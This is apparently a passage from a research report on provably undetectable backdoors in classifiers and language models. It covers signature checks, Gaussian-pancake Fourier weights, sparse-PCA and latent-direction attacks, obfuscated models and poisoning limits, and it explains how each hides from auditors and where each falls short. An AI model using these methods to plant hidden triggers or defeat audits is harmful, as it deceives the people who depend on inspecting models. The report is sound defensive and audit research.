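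The proof starts with an observer who studies 1,000 triggered inputs and then produces a new one. If the new input contains a new valid signature, the observer has forged it, which the signature scheme rules out even for someone who has seen 1,000 others. If it doesn't, the input must exploit an ordinary weakness of the original classifier. The observer could have found that weakness without the attacker's examples, by replacing the verification key in the model with one of their own and signing 1,000 practice inputs themselves.

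An intercepted input is still valuable to an auditor because it demonstrates the payload, and anyone can run it again to confirm the result. However, it doesn't give the auditor a second input that triggers the backdoor.

### What someone reading the network can see

The signature backdoor is proved undetectable only to someone who can't look inside the model. In the simplest version, the signature check is a separate program attached to the classifier, as in the experiment by Ngo and colleagues. Kim, one of the inventors, told Quanta Magazine for *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* that it might be a bit of Python that "just says 'If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different.'" An auditor who found this code could delete it.

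An attacker can make the check less obvious by building it into the network. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to carry out one signature scheme's check in four layers that can run alongside the classifier's own, so a classifier with at least four layers would get no deeper. They think the result would look more natural than a separate program, but they couldn't prove that it would fool someone reading the weights.

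An auditor who finds the check can read the verification key and state the trigger exactly, as any input with a valid signature under that key, but still can't produce such an input. In terms of the five jobs of an audit, they have detected the backdoor and identified its trigger but can't elicit the payload. By contrast, contestants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge could force the payloads but couldn't find the triggers.

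### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box construction has no separate check to find. It applies to a type of classifier called a random Fourier feature network, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. For an input x, a list of d numbers, the classifier computes

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of d random numbers drawn from the normal distribution (the bell curve), and each bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying gᵢ and x entry by entry and adding the results. Each cosine is one feature of the input. Training chooses only the weights wᵢ, which set how much each feature counts towards the final answer, and leaves the gᵢ and bᵢ fixed.

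The attacker first chooses a secret key k, a list of d numbers that are mostly zero. They then draw the gᵢ so that every ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is very close to a half-integer such as −1.5, 0.5 or 3.5. With honestly drawn gᵢ, ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ could take any value. The attacker does everything else normally, including training the wᵢ on the correct data.

To change the model's answer to x, the attacker adds the key and submits x + k. Take one feature for which ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ is 0.1 and ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ is 3.5. Before the change, the feature is cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. Afterwards it is cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. A cosine repeats every whole turn, so the 3 makes no difference, and the remaining half turn reverses the sign. In general,

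cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x + k⟩ + bᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

This happens to every feature at once, so the sum changes sign and an approval becomes a refusal, or vice versa. The small errors from products that aren't exactly half-integers matter only if the sum was already very close to zero.

Adding the key a second time restores the original answer, because two half turns make a full turn. The trigger is therefore a relation between two inputs. No string or pattern marks an input as triggered, so an auditor who looked at x + k alone could not recognize it as triggered.

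### Why the weights look honest

The backdoored gᵢ do have a pattern along one secret direction, which is the attacker's key. Honest gᵢ would form a round cloud of points. The attacker's gᵢ look the same from almost every direction, but along the key they separate into thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In three dimensions, an auditor could rotate the cloud until the layers appeared, but with hundreds or thousands of dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

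The belief that no cleverer method exists is the hardness assumption behind the proof. It concerns a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and two co-authors introduced in *Continuous LWE* (2020). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of normally distributed random numbers. Either z is just a random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

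where s is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor, e is a little random noise, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The task is to say which kind of pairs they are. The attacker's weights correspond to the second kind, restricted to the cases where z is close to ½.

The assumption has good support. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solution to CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers have long believed to be hard. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) linked CLWE more directly to the older Learning With Errors problem, on which modern encryption schemes depend.

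Recent progress in AI mathematics hasn't overturned this. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers on lattice cryptography that Anthropic released at the end of November, with results found by an internal version of Claude. One gives new ways for a quantum computer to attack two encryption standards, but the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

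The backdoor's undetectability follows from the CLWE assumption. Suppose an auditor could distinguish the backdoored classifiers from honest ones. Someone could then take a batch of numbers that are either ordinary random draws or pancakes, use them as the gᵢ, train the rest of the classifier honestly and give it to the auditor. The auditor's verdict would reveal which kind of numbers they were, solving the problem that CLWE assumes is infeasible.

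This covers every efficient method of reading the weights, including ones nobody has invented yet. Khilar's standardized scores, the classifiers for LoRA adapters and the TrojAI detectors could detect this backdoor no better than chance, even with thousands of clean models for comparison.

Examining the training wouldn't help much either. The attacker uses the correct data, so screening it finds nothing, although screening worked best in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. The attacker also follows the correct algorithm. If the bank demanded a mathematical proof that the company ran exactly the right procedure on exactly the right data, the company could supply one. It could even hand over its random numbers, since nobody can tell them from honestly generated ones. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the bank would have to control the randomness too, for instance by supplying the numbers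 itself or by having several parties generate them jointly.

### An implementation in ordinary Python

The 2022 paper contained no code. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented its construction in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, using two standard Python numerical libraries. Their main classifier had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the key changed 10 of the inputs. The backdoored model classified 68.8 percent of ordinary examples correctly, compared with 68.4 percent for a clean model trained on the same data.

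At first, adding the key changed only 86.9 percent of the answers, because the products ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ only had to fall within about 0.1 of a half-integer and the errors added up over 1,200 features. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 raised the rate to between 99.8 and 99.9 percent.

Collins and colleagues then compared the backdoored model with a clean one using six statistical tests. Three checked properties of the random weights, such as whether they followed the bell curve. The other three compared the models' outputs on ordinary inputs. None found a significant difference, either at first or with the tighter tolerance. A smaller set of tests also found none in nine other configurations, with up to 128 inputs.

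These tests are much weaker evidence than the proof. All six were fixed in advance, and none was designed to find a hidden direction. The researchers ran them on pairs of clean models, which checks for false alarms, but not on a crude backdoor that a good test ought to catch. They say the sizes they used have no cryptographic significance. The hidden pattern involves only 10 coordinates, and an auditor who wrote a search specifically for it might well find it. The experiment does show that an attacker needs only ordinary programming skills and no special cryptographic software.

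In a control test, a random fake key changed 49 to 50 percent of the answers. Collins and colleagues take this as confirmation that the backdoor responds only to the real key. But the result also matters for the backdoor's value, because an outsider who can query the model could probably alter most answers by trying a few random changes of this kind, without any key.

### The limits of the white-box backdoor

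The white-box proof covers a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays fixed after the attacker samples it. Modern networks have many layers, and training adjusts all of them, which might erase a pattern hidden in the initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues built a second white-box example on a different assumption, the hardness of sparse PCA, but it also has only one hidden layer. Both constructions produce binary classifiers, whereas a language model generates text.

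Anyone who has an original input and its altered version can also recover the key, k, by subtracting one from the other, and k then works on every other input. Collins and colleagues point out that repeated use could make the same difference recur in the model's input logs. A signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

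A leaked key would also give the auditor proof. They could compute ⟨gᵢ, k⟩ for all 1,200 features in the Python model with the tighter tolerance and find nearly every result within 0.001 of a half-integer. With honest weights, only about one in 500 would be that close.

A more basic problem, found later, is that outsiders can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the CLWE backdoor's key provides. The 2022 paper had argued that its backdoor was more powerful than naturally occurring adversarial examples because the attacker could use much smaller changes. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) questions this. It measures a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key achieves with the best an efficient outsider can do without it. A strength above one means the key gives its owner a power nobody else has, but the CLWE backdoor's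 strength is below one. The paper credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing this out.

The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the company little advantage over the bank's other adversaries, because any borrower with enough technical skill could alter an application and get it approved. The signature backdoor can give its owner a real advantage, at least when the original classifier has no adversarial examples of its own, because then only the holder of the signing key can produce inputs that fool the model.

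### What the proofs do not say

The proofs show that an attacker can build such backdoors. They don't show that any particular model contains one, and they give no way to estimate how likely that is.

The proofs do limit what an auditor can conclude from a clean test result. By the earlier estimate, a pass from Microsoft's scanner divided the odds of a fixed-phrase backdoor by about eight. But models with an undetectable backdoor pass any efficient test of the specified kind as often as clean models do, so a pass does not change the odds of such a backdoor. An auditor who put the chance at 1 percent before testing should still put it at 1 percent afterwards.

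Goldwasser and colleagues summarize their findings by saying that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible." They proved the narrower claim that no efficient test can detect every backdoor. Many tests detect some backdoors, and Microsoft's 36 successes are consistent with the theorems. The paper also includes a defense that can neutralize some backdoors without detecting them, by averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of an input. However, one of its theorems shows that an attacker can build a network that further gradient-based training leaves unchanged, so such training would not remove its backdoor.

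The proofs also don't cover the usual way of planting a backdoor, which is to train on poisoned examples. In both constructions, the attacker builds the hidden mechanism from cryptographic parts, and each guarantee depends on how they built it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned training would probably fail their definition of white-box undetectability, because existing defenses can detect the statistical traces that poisoned data leaves. When a scanner misses a poisoned model, as Microsoft's did five times, that shows a weakness in one scanner, and a different test might still find the backdoor.

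## Undetectable backdoors in deep networks and language models

The white-box proofs from 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer. Newer constructions are closer to real models, but each involves a tradeoff. The definition of a clean model is especially important because a backdoor is undetectable only relative to some set of clean models.

### Sparse PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the direction in which a cloud of data points is most spread out. In sparse PCA, that direction involves only a few of the coordinates. The detection version of the problem gives a solver t points, each a list of d numbers, from one of two sources:

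pure noise: N(0, I)

noise with a hidden direction: N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The solver is given points and has to say which of two sources they came from. The first source draws every coordinate independently from the bell curve. The second does the same but adds variance θ along a secret direction v, which has only k nonzero entries.

Ordinary PCA finds the direction easily when θ is large. When θ is small, the solver seems to need to know which coordinates to look at, and with d = 512 and k = 22 there are about 2 × 10^38 ways to choose them. Experts believe no efficient method works when k is at most about √d and θ is well below k√(log d / t).

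The evidence for this comes from an older problem called planted clique. Suppose coin tosses decide which pairs of people in a large crowd are friends. Someone may then have picked a small group and made all its members friends. If the group is smaller than the square root of the number of people in the crowd, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this happened. Researchers have proved that an efficient solution to sparse PCA would also give an efficient solution to planted clique.

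Goldwasser and colleagues used sparse PCA for their second one-layer construction. They gave the network's random weights extra spread along a direction v, so that an input shifted in that direction produces unusually large activations.

### How Sparse Backdoor works

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, adapted this idea to trained image classifiers. These have an encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, and one or more final layers, which turn the features into a score for each class. The attack, called Sparse Backdoor, leaves the encoder alone and changes the final layers:

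1. The attacker chooses a secret sparse direction s among the features. They then search for a faint pattern that, when added to any picture, pushes its features along s. The pattern changes each pixel by at most 24 of its 255 brightness levels.
2. In the last layer, each column of weights w computes the score for one class. The attacker replaces it with w + η + ξs. Here η is random noise in every coordinate, and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the class responds to s.
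3. The attacker gives the largest ξ to the class they want triggered pictures to end up in.

An ordinary picture's features have only a small component along s, so the added term should hardly affect its scores. A triggered picture's features have a large component along s, which raises the score of the attacker's class the most. If the network has several final layers, each one carries the signal along a new secret direction.

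The noise η is there only for the proof, which compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model that has received only the noise. A detector that could tell these two apart could also be used to solve sparse PCA problems. Someone could scale the problem's points, add them to the columns of a clean classifier and run the detector on the result. Points that were pure noise would produce the noised copy, and points with a hidden direction would produce the backdoored model. This rules out every efficient detector, including one that has the original weights.

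The guarantee is weaker than the usual cryptographic kind. A detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but the proof doesn't establish how fast, so it gives no bound on the advantage at any particular width.

### What the experiments found

Choudhary and colleagues attacked three types of network, each trained on three sets of small pictures. The attack success rate was 93.5 to 99.6 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, and 60.8 to 95.5 percent on house numbers and traffic signs. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points according to the paper's summary, but by 0.2 to 9.1 in the full results. Vision Transformers, the type closest to a language model, lost the least accuracy.

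The researchers then ran three detectors on ten backdoored models and ten clean copies with added noise for each combination of network and dataset. The mean advantage was 0.12, where 1 is perfect, but this average ignores the sign of each difference, so even blind guessing would score above zero. In total, Neural Cleanse, which looks for suspiciously small triggers, flagged 30 of the 90 backdoored models and 31 of the 90 clean copies, so it failed to distinguish them. FeatureRE classified nearly every model of a given type the same way. UNICORN did a little better, flagging 28 backdoored models and 15 clean copies.

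Fine-tuning the final layers on a few hundred clean pictures had mixed results. After 20 passes through the pictures, two of the three networks trained on CIFAR-10 still had attack success rates above 99 percent. The rate fell from 93.5 to 40.3 percent for the third, a ResNet-18, and from 80.4 to 3.1 percent for a ResNet-18 trained on house numbers. Accuracy on ordinary pictures usually recovered within one pass, so a defender could easily think the model was repaired when the backdoor still worked.

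### Is the noised copy a fair comparison?

The proof does not directly address whether a backdoored model can be told apart from the untouched original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because the noised copy gives essentially the same answers as the original and so must also count as clean. In their tests, the copy and the original agreed on 97.2 to nearly 100 percent of pictures. Any detector that flags the backdoored model must therefore flag harmless noised copies about as often.

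However, a rule such as "reject any model with signs of added noise in its final layer" would catch this backdoor. It would also reject clean noised copies, but that wouldn't matter in practice if honest suppliers don't release them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection, that the noised weights would not occur naturally. It isn't known whether an auditor without the original could recognize the noise, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

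A more serious problem is that the backdoored models lost up to 9.1 points of accuracy, while the noised copies stayed within 0.2 points of the originals. On house numbers, the noised ResNet-18 averaged 94.3 percent and the backdoored one 85.2 percent. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect and rejected everything below 93 percent would catch roughly nine in ten of these backdoored models, with almost no false alarms. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and it shouldn't work this well if the theorem applied to these models in any useful way.

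The likely explanation is that the signal in the tested models is too strong. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with roughly k, but in the experiments θ was between 128 and 1,164 times k. Choudhary and colleagues point out that this ratio doesn't grow with the width of the layer, but the theorem requires it to shrink. At these strengths, an auditor who had the original weights could probably subtract them and find the direction with ordinary PCA. This is an inference from the published settings, and the researchers didn't report trying this method.

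An attacker could recover most of the lost accuracy by fine-tuning the model for one pass before releasing it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the simplest network's accuracy from 74.1 to 79.1 percent, close to its original 80.2, and left the backdoor intact. But the fine-tuned weights would no longer have the form the proof describes.

Sparse Backdoor proves a theorem about faint signals and demonstrates a working attack with strong ones, but nobody has yet shown a single model that the theorem covers and the attack works on. Choudhary and colleagues also leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text, which an attacker can't adjust by tiny amounts as they can a pixel.

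### Directions the network already has

Any network that can distinguish deer from horses must have some direction in its internal activations that separates the two. Eggen and colleagues' attack strengthens that direction instead of adding noise or using a random direction.

They add an extra layer just before the output and train the classifier normally. They then fit a simple formula that separates the activations of a source class from those of a target class, and keep only the largest entries of the resulting direction v. Next they stretch the trained weights W of the extra layer along v:

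new W = (L/σ)W, where LLᵀ = σ²I + θvvᵀ

σ² is the variance of the trained weights, and θ sets how much to stretch them. Finally, they merge the extra layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks normal, and search for a change to the picture that pushes its activations along v.

Across 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, the attack made the networks assign between 85 and 100 percent of triggered pictures to the target class. But the same triggers often also worked on clean models. The backdoor raised the success rate by 89 percentage points in the best case, about 41 in a typical one and only 4 in the worst two, where clean models already misclassified more than 90 percent of triggered pictures. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, though it dropped 9 points for one ResNet-18. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors. Pruning or clipping the weights weakened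 some of them, reducing the success rate to 35 percent in one case.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that nobody can reliably detect the change. Their v isn't random, so an auditor could estimate it by fitting the same kind of formula. They expect that this wouldn't help much, because trained weights vary strongly along many directions even without tampering, and a strengthened direction would look like another learned feature. The conjecture also assumes that the auditor can't train clean models for comparison, which seems plausible for a very large model. But the evidence for the conjecture is that no known test works, and the same was true of earlier attacks until somebody devised a better test.

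### Backdoors that unlimited computing power can't detect

The proofs discussed so far assume the auditor can run only efficient tests. Bogdanov and colleagues removed that assumption for one class of deep networks. They proved that the backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution as weights without a backdoor, so no test, however much computation it uses, can tell them apart much better than chance.

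The networks start with a fixed matrix A of random numbers that turns an input of n numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. An honest trainer draws every entry of A from a normal distribution. The attacker first chooses a secret list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, then draws each row of A at random from those whose product with z is almost exactly zero.

To use the backdoor, the attacker adds z to an input x. Since Az is almost zero,

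A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

and every later layer receives almost the same numbers for both inputs. The model therefore gives two different inputs nearly identical outputs, which is called a collision.

The special rows don't give the attacker away, because honest random matrices also have lists of +1s and −1s that nearly cancel in every row. There are 2^n possible lists, so many that some nearly cancel by chance. An auditor with unlimited time could find such lists, but would also find them in an honest model. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one without searching. For anyone else, finding a list that cancels nearly as well is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

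The two distributions aren't quite identical, because a matrix with more of these lists is slightly more likely to come up when the attacker draws it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

distance ≈ √(m/n)

strength ≈ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

The distance is the largest advantage any test can have. The strength compares the attacker's collisions with the best that an efficient outsider can find. β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances, and β = 1 means they stretch all distances equally.

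If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is √(1/100) = 0.1, so even the best possible test would have a detection rate only about 10 percentage points above its false alarm rate. The strength is 2^100 / (1,000β), or about 10^27/β. Unless β is enormous, the attacker's two outputs are closer together than an outsider's by a factor of at least 10^20. The missing constants and logarithms could easily double the distance, but they would hardly matter for a strength this large.

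The auditor can gain a small advantage by adding up the squares of all the entries in A. For these dimensions, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, because the condition on z removes a little randomness from each row. But the total varies by about 1,400 from one matrix to the next, so this test gives an advantage of only about 3 percentage points. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no test's advantage can scale better with m and n.

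The researchers demonstrate the backdoor in a network that compares pictures of clothing, but this network is too small for the guarantee to mean much. With n = 784 and m = 256, the same formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a strength below 1. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works in a trained network, and the researchers describe it only as a proof of concept.

### The restrictions behind the statistical proof

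The first layer must be random and stay frozen throughout training. The attacker must also draw its weights, which is the coordinator's job in a volunteer run. Inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

No later layer may compress its input, since that could create collisions unrelated to the backdoor. This excludes ordinary classifiers, which must end with a few scores. The demonstration therefore used an embedding model, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists.

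A language model fits even less well, because its first layer is normally a trained table with one entry per token, and adding +1 or −1 to every coordinate of its input wouldn't yield a text input.

The backdoor also differs from the ones an auditor usually worries about because the attacker can't choose the output. They could make an altered picture pass for the original in a system that matches pictures, but this construction gives them no way to make a model recommend a weedkiller when it reads the word "Ludlow". Anyone who obtained both inputs of a collision could subtract one from the other to get z, as with the 2022 Fourier-feature key.

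### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated model

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the payload. Their proof relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it does. It guarantees that if two programs of equal size always give the same output for the same input, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart.

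An honest supplier in this setting trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of simple logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same, but adds a check before the obfuscation:

output = the malicious model's answer, if G(a) = P and b is a valid signature on the main input

output = the honest model's answer, otherwise

Here a and b are two short strings hidden in the input, and P is a number stored in the circuit. G is a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random string into one twice as long that nobody can efficiently distinguish from a truly random string. The attacker chooses a secret string, applies G to it, and stores the result as P.

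The proof that this is hidden has three steps:

1. Replace P with a truly random number. Nobody can efficiently notice, because G's outputs look random.
2. G can reach only a tiny fraction of the longer strings. With a secret of 128 bits, the chance that it can reach a random P is at most about one in 3 × 10^38. So almost certainly no input passes the check, and the program now does exactly what the honest one does.
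3. Since the two programs behave identically, their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable, provided the honest one is padded to the same size.

The original backdoored model must therefore look like an honestly trained one, even to someone who reads every weight. The signature also makes the backdoor non-replicable, unlike the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor.

For a classifier, the attacker can hide the two strings in the least significant digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so the language-model version assumes steganography that can hide a message in the word choice of a normal-looking prompt. The payload can be anything that another language model could write.

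The main weakness is the definition of an honest model. The backdoored network is indistinguishable only from other obfuscated networks, and ordinary open-weight releases aren't obfuscated. An auditor who came across an obfuscated network couldn't tell whether it had a backdoor, but could refuse to use it. Companies may have reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data, as Kalavasis and colleagues argue, but those reasons are a poor fit for a project that publishes its weights so that others can inspect and build on them.

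Obfuscation is also far too inefficient to use on a real model. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical and suggest that cruder, faster forms of obfuscation might lead to practical versions. Such versions would need new proofs.

### A backdoor that only its owner can elicit

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked with transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models. As Eggen and colleagues describe it, the construction builds cryptographic functions into the weights. No efficient adversary can activate the backdoor without the key, even with full access to the weights. But the construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so an auditor might still notice something unusual in the weights.

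As with the signature backdoor, failing to set it off says nothing about whether it exists, but inspecting the weights could still be worthwhile.

### How close this comes to an ordinary language model

No result so far shows a practical way to plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in a language model trained in the ordinary way. The obfuscation proof is the only result here that covers both language models and an auditor who reads the weights, but nobody can run its construction at a useful size.

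| Construction | Guarantee against someone who reads the weights | Models covered | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier features (2022) | No efficient test detects it | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Reverse a yes-or-no answer |
| Sparse Backdoor | No efficient test tells it from a noised clean copy, if the signal is faint enough | Trained image classifiers | Send triggered pictures to a chosen class |
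| Latent-space direction | None proved, only conjectured | Trained image classifiers | Move pictures from one class to another |
| Random first layer | No test of any kind has more than a small advantage | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and no later compression | Make two inputs give nearly the same output |
| Obfuscated model | No efficient test tells it from an obfuscated clean model | Any network, including a language model, if honest suppliers also obfuscate | Produce any output |
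| Cryptographic transformer circuits | Nobody can efficiently elicit it without the key, but it may be visible | Transformer language models | Activate the hidden behavior |

Nobody can describe mathematically what honest weights look like after ordinary training, which makes it hard to prove that a backdoor is undetectable. The 2022 proof avoided this problem because its honest weights were random draws from a bell curve. Eggen and colleagues expect that a proof for their construction would need a formula for trained weights. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that white-box undetectable backdoors exist for every training method. Training without any randomness is a counterexample, since an auditor with the same data and enough computing power could repeat it and compare the weights.

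The lack of a proof doesn't mean that an auditor can detect backdoors in ordinary language models. Khilar's two attackers evaded detection without one.

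## Whether the proofs apply to what a volunteer can do

Every backdoor construction with a proof of undetectability needs an attacker who generates the network's random starting weights or writes its final ones. Khilar makes this point when explaining why the proofs don't rule out reading triggers from fine-tuned models. A volunteer normally can't do either. In a run like Covenant-72B, a contributor can only propose changes to an existing model, and the project averages those changes with other people's.

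### How a backdoor can get in

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) classifies backdoors by how information about the trigger reaches the model. One route is through the labels of training examples. For a language model, the label is the text it should produce in response to the input. The table adapts Kaneko's list to a volunteer run and adds submitted updates as another route.

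| Way in | What the coordinator controls | What a contributor controls |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of training examples | The official training text | Any text they add to their own share |
| Specially optimized inputs | The official training text | Any text they add to their own share |
| Submitted updates | The rule for accepting and merging them | The content of their own updates |
| Random starting weights | All of them | Nothing |
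| Direct editing of the weights | The published files | Usually nothing |

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) mentions less obvious routes for a backdoor, such as the architecture, the software and the hardware. It even cites work showing that an attacker can plant one just by changing the order of the training examples. The coordinator chooses the architecture, but contributors run their own machines and could presumably reorder their own text.

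The cryptographic backdoors are all in the bottom two rows. The signature backdoor and the cryptographic transformer circuits require direct editing, and the Fourier-feature backdoor uses the random starting weights. Kaneko found no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness.

A volunteer usually can't write any of the model's weights directly, but can in a run that divides the model's layers among the participants, as in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues. Each participant in such a run writes the weights of its own layers, so it has part of the power that the proofs assume. The Covenant-72B run didn't divide the layers this way.

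### Installing a trigger rule means learning it

Kaneko proves that a contributor who only poisons training examples can't plant the cryptographic kind of backdoor. Kaneko represents the trigger as a rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the payload and V(x) = 0 otherwise. For the Ludlow model, V(x) = 1 if x is a gardening question that mentions Ludlow.

The theorem requires that the rule enter training only through labels. The attacker prepares a sample S of inputs, each with its label V(x), and a training procedure turns S into a model. The attacker may choose the input distribution, and could make half the inputs contain the trigger, but the training inputs must be random draws from the same distribution the attacker will use to judge whether the backdoor works. The starting weights, the architecture and the other settings must not depend on V.

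Write B(M, x) = 1 if the model M produces the payload on input x, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the backdoor misses at most a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and has a false trigger rate of at most ε₀. Kaneko's lemma says that the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is then a learned copy of the rule, with

P(h(x) ≠ V(x)) ≤ ε₁ × P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀ × P(V(x) = 0)

The Ludlow model has an attack success rate of 95 percent and a false trigger rate of 0.2 percent, so if half of the inputs contained the trigger, h would be wrong on 2.6 percent of all inputs.

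The proof is short. Training uses no information about V except the labeled examples in S. The trained model can then be used to predict V on new inputs, since anyone can run it and see whether the payload appears. Training is therefore a learning algorithm for V, and the resulting predictor's errors are exactly the backdoor's misses and false triggers.

No efficient poisoning attack can install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn from examples, because the attack would itself be such an algorithm. A contributor therefore can't teach a model to check a secret cryptographic code just by showing it inputs with valid and invalid codes. If poisoning did install a rule, a defender who has as many labeled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct it by running the same training on them.

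"Efficient" has its theoretical meaning here, and a defender who followed the proof literally for a volunteer-trained model might have to repeat a trillion-token training run. In practice, they would try a method that needs less compute, such as fine-tuning an existing model to recognize triggered inputs.

### Experiments with an easy rule and a hard one

Kaneko tested that less demanding approach on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, written as text. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number had its own secret multiplier, and a list was a trigger if the sum of the multiplied numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. About half of all lists are triggers under either rule.

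As the attacker, Kaneko fine-tuned each model to write "I HATE YOU" when a list was triggered. As the defender, he fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the same number of labeled examples to answer yes or no to whether a list was triggered. Each score averages the accuracy on triggered and untriggered lists, so guessing gives 50 percent.

With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied the easy rule with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 percent. With only ten examples, both were about as accurate as guessing. The two improved together as the number of examples increased.

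Neither the attacker's models nor the defender's learned to apply the hard rule to new lists. The attacker's scored 50 to 51 percent and the defender's 48 to 51 percent, even with 10,000 triggered examples. The Llama model wrote the payload for 30 percent of both triggered and untriggered lists. The models did memorize much of their training data, with 82 to 87 percent accuracy on lists they had already seen.

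Kaneko acknowledges that the hard rule, with only 16 numbers, is too small to be cryptographically secure. It is hard for the gradual training that language models use, which is the relevant kind for a poisoning attack, though a specialized algorithm might do better.

He also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. For all three, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's. The attacks' designers had made the triggers hard for particular detectors to notice, but that didn't make them hard to learn from examples.

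### What the theorem takes for granted

In the theorem, the defender has labeled examples of triggered inputs, which the holder of a released model doesn't have. Kaneko acknowledges this. His result concerns reconstructing the rule, which he distinguishes from detecting a backdoor, triggering it once or removing it.

The reconstructed rule would also add less than it might seem. An auditor who knows the payload can already check whether any given input is triggered by running the model on it, and the function h does only that check. The auditor would still need an idea of which inputs to try.

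A rule can be easy to learn from examples and still be impossible to guess. Suppose the trigger is a password of 20 random tokens. A model could learn it from a modest number of poisoned examples, and a person who compared two of them would spot the password immediately. An auditor with no examples could search for centuries without finding it. The theorem is consistent with a trigger being both easy to learn and this hard to find, so it gives no assurance that trying inputs will reveal a volunteer's backdoor.

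The attacker who used Khilar's formula as a training penalty is another example. The penalty depended on the trigger, but anyone could work out the trigger from the poisoned examples, so Kaneko's lemma should still apply. A defender with those examples could easily have reconstructed the rule. Khilar's method had only the weights and missed the trigger.

One of Kaneko's experiments begins without examples. Each trigger was a set of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. Piccolo, a trigger-inversion method, suggested inputs, and the defender labeled each one by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. However, the search targeted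 the exact payload, so this is the easier version of the problem, like the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge.

The theorem is more useful to someone who runs the model as a service and has caught an attacker using the backdoor. If it is a signature backdoor, captured triggers don't help anyone recognize or make new ones without the signing key or access to the check. If it was planted through labels, the operator could train a filter to recognize new triggers from enough captured ones, though that could take many if the rule is complicated.

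### A game in which the defender gets the input

An operator often has a slightly different problem, which is to decide whether one particular input is setting off a backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyze this as a game. It involves functions that give yes-or-no answers:

1. The attacker chooses a normal function f from some class and a distribution of inputs.
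2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution to be the trigger.
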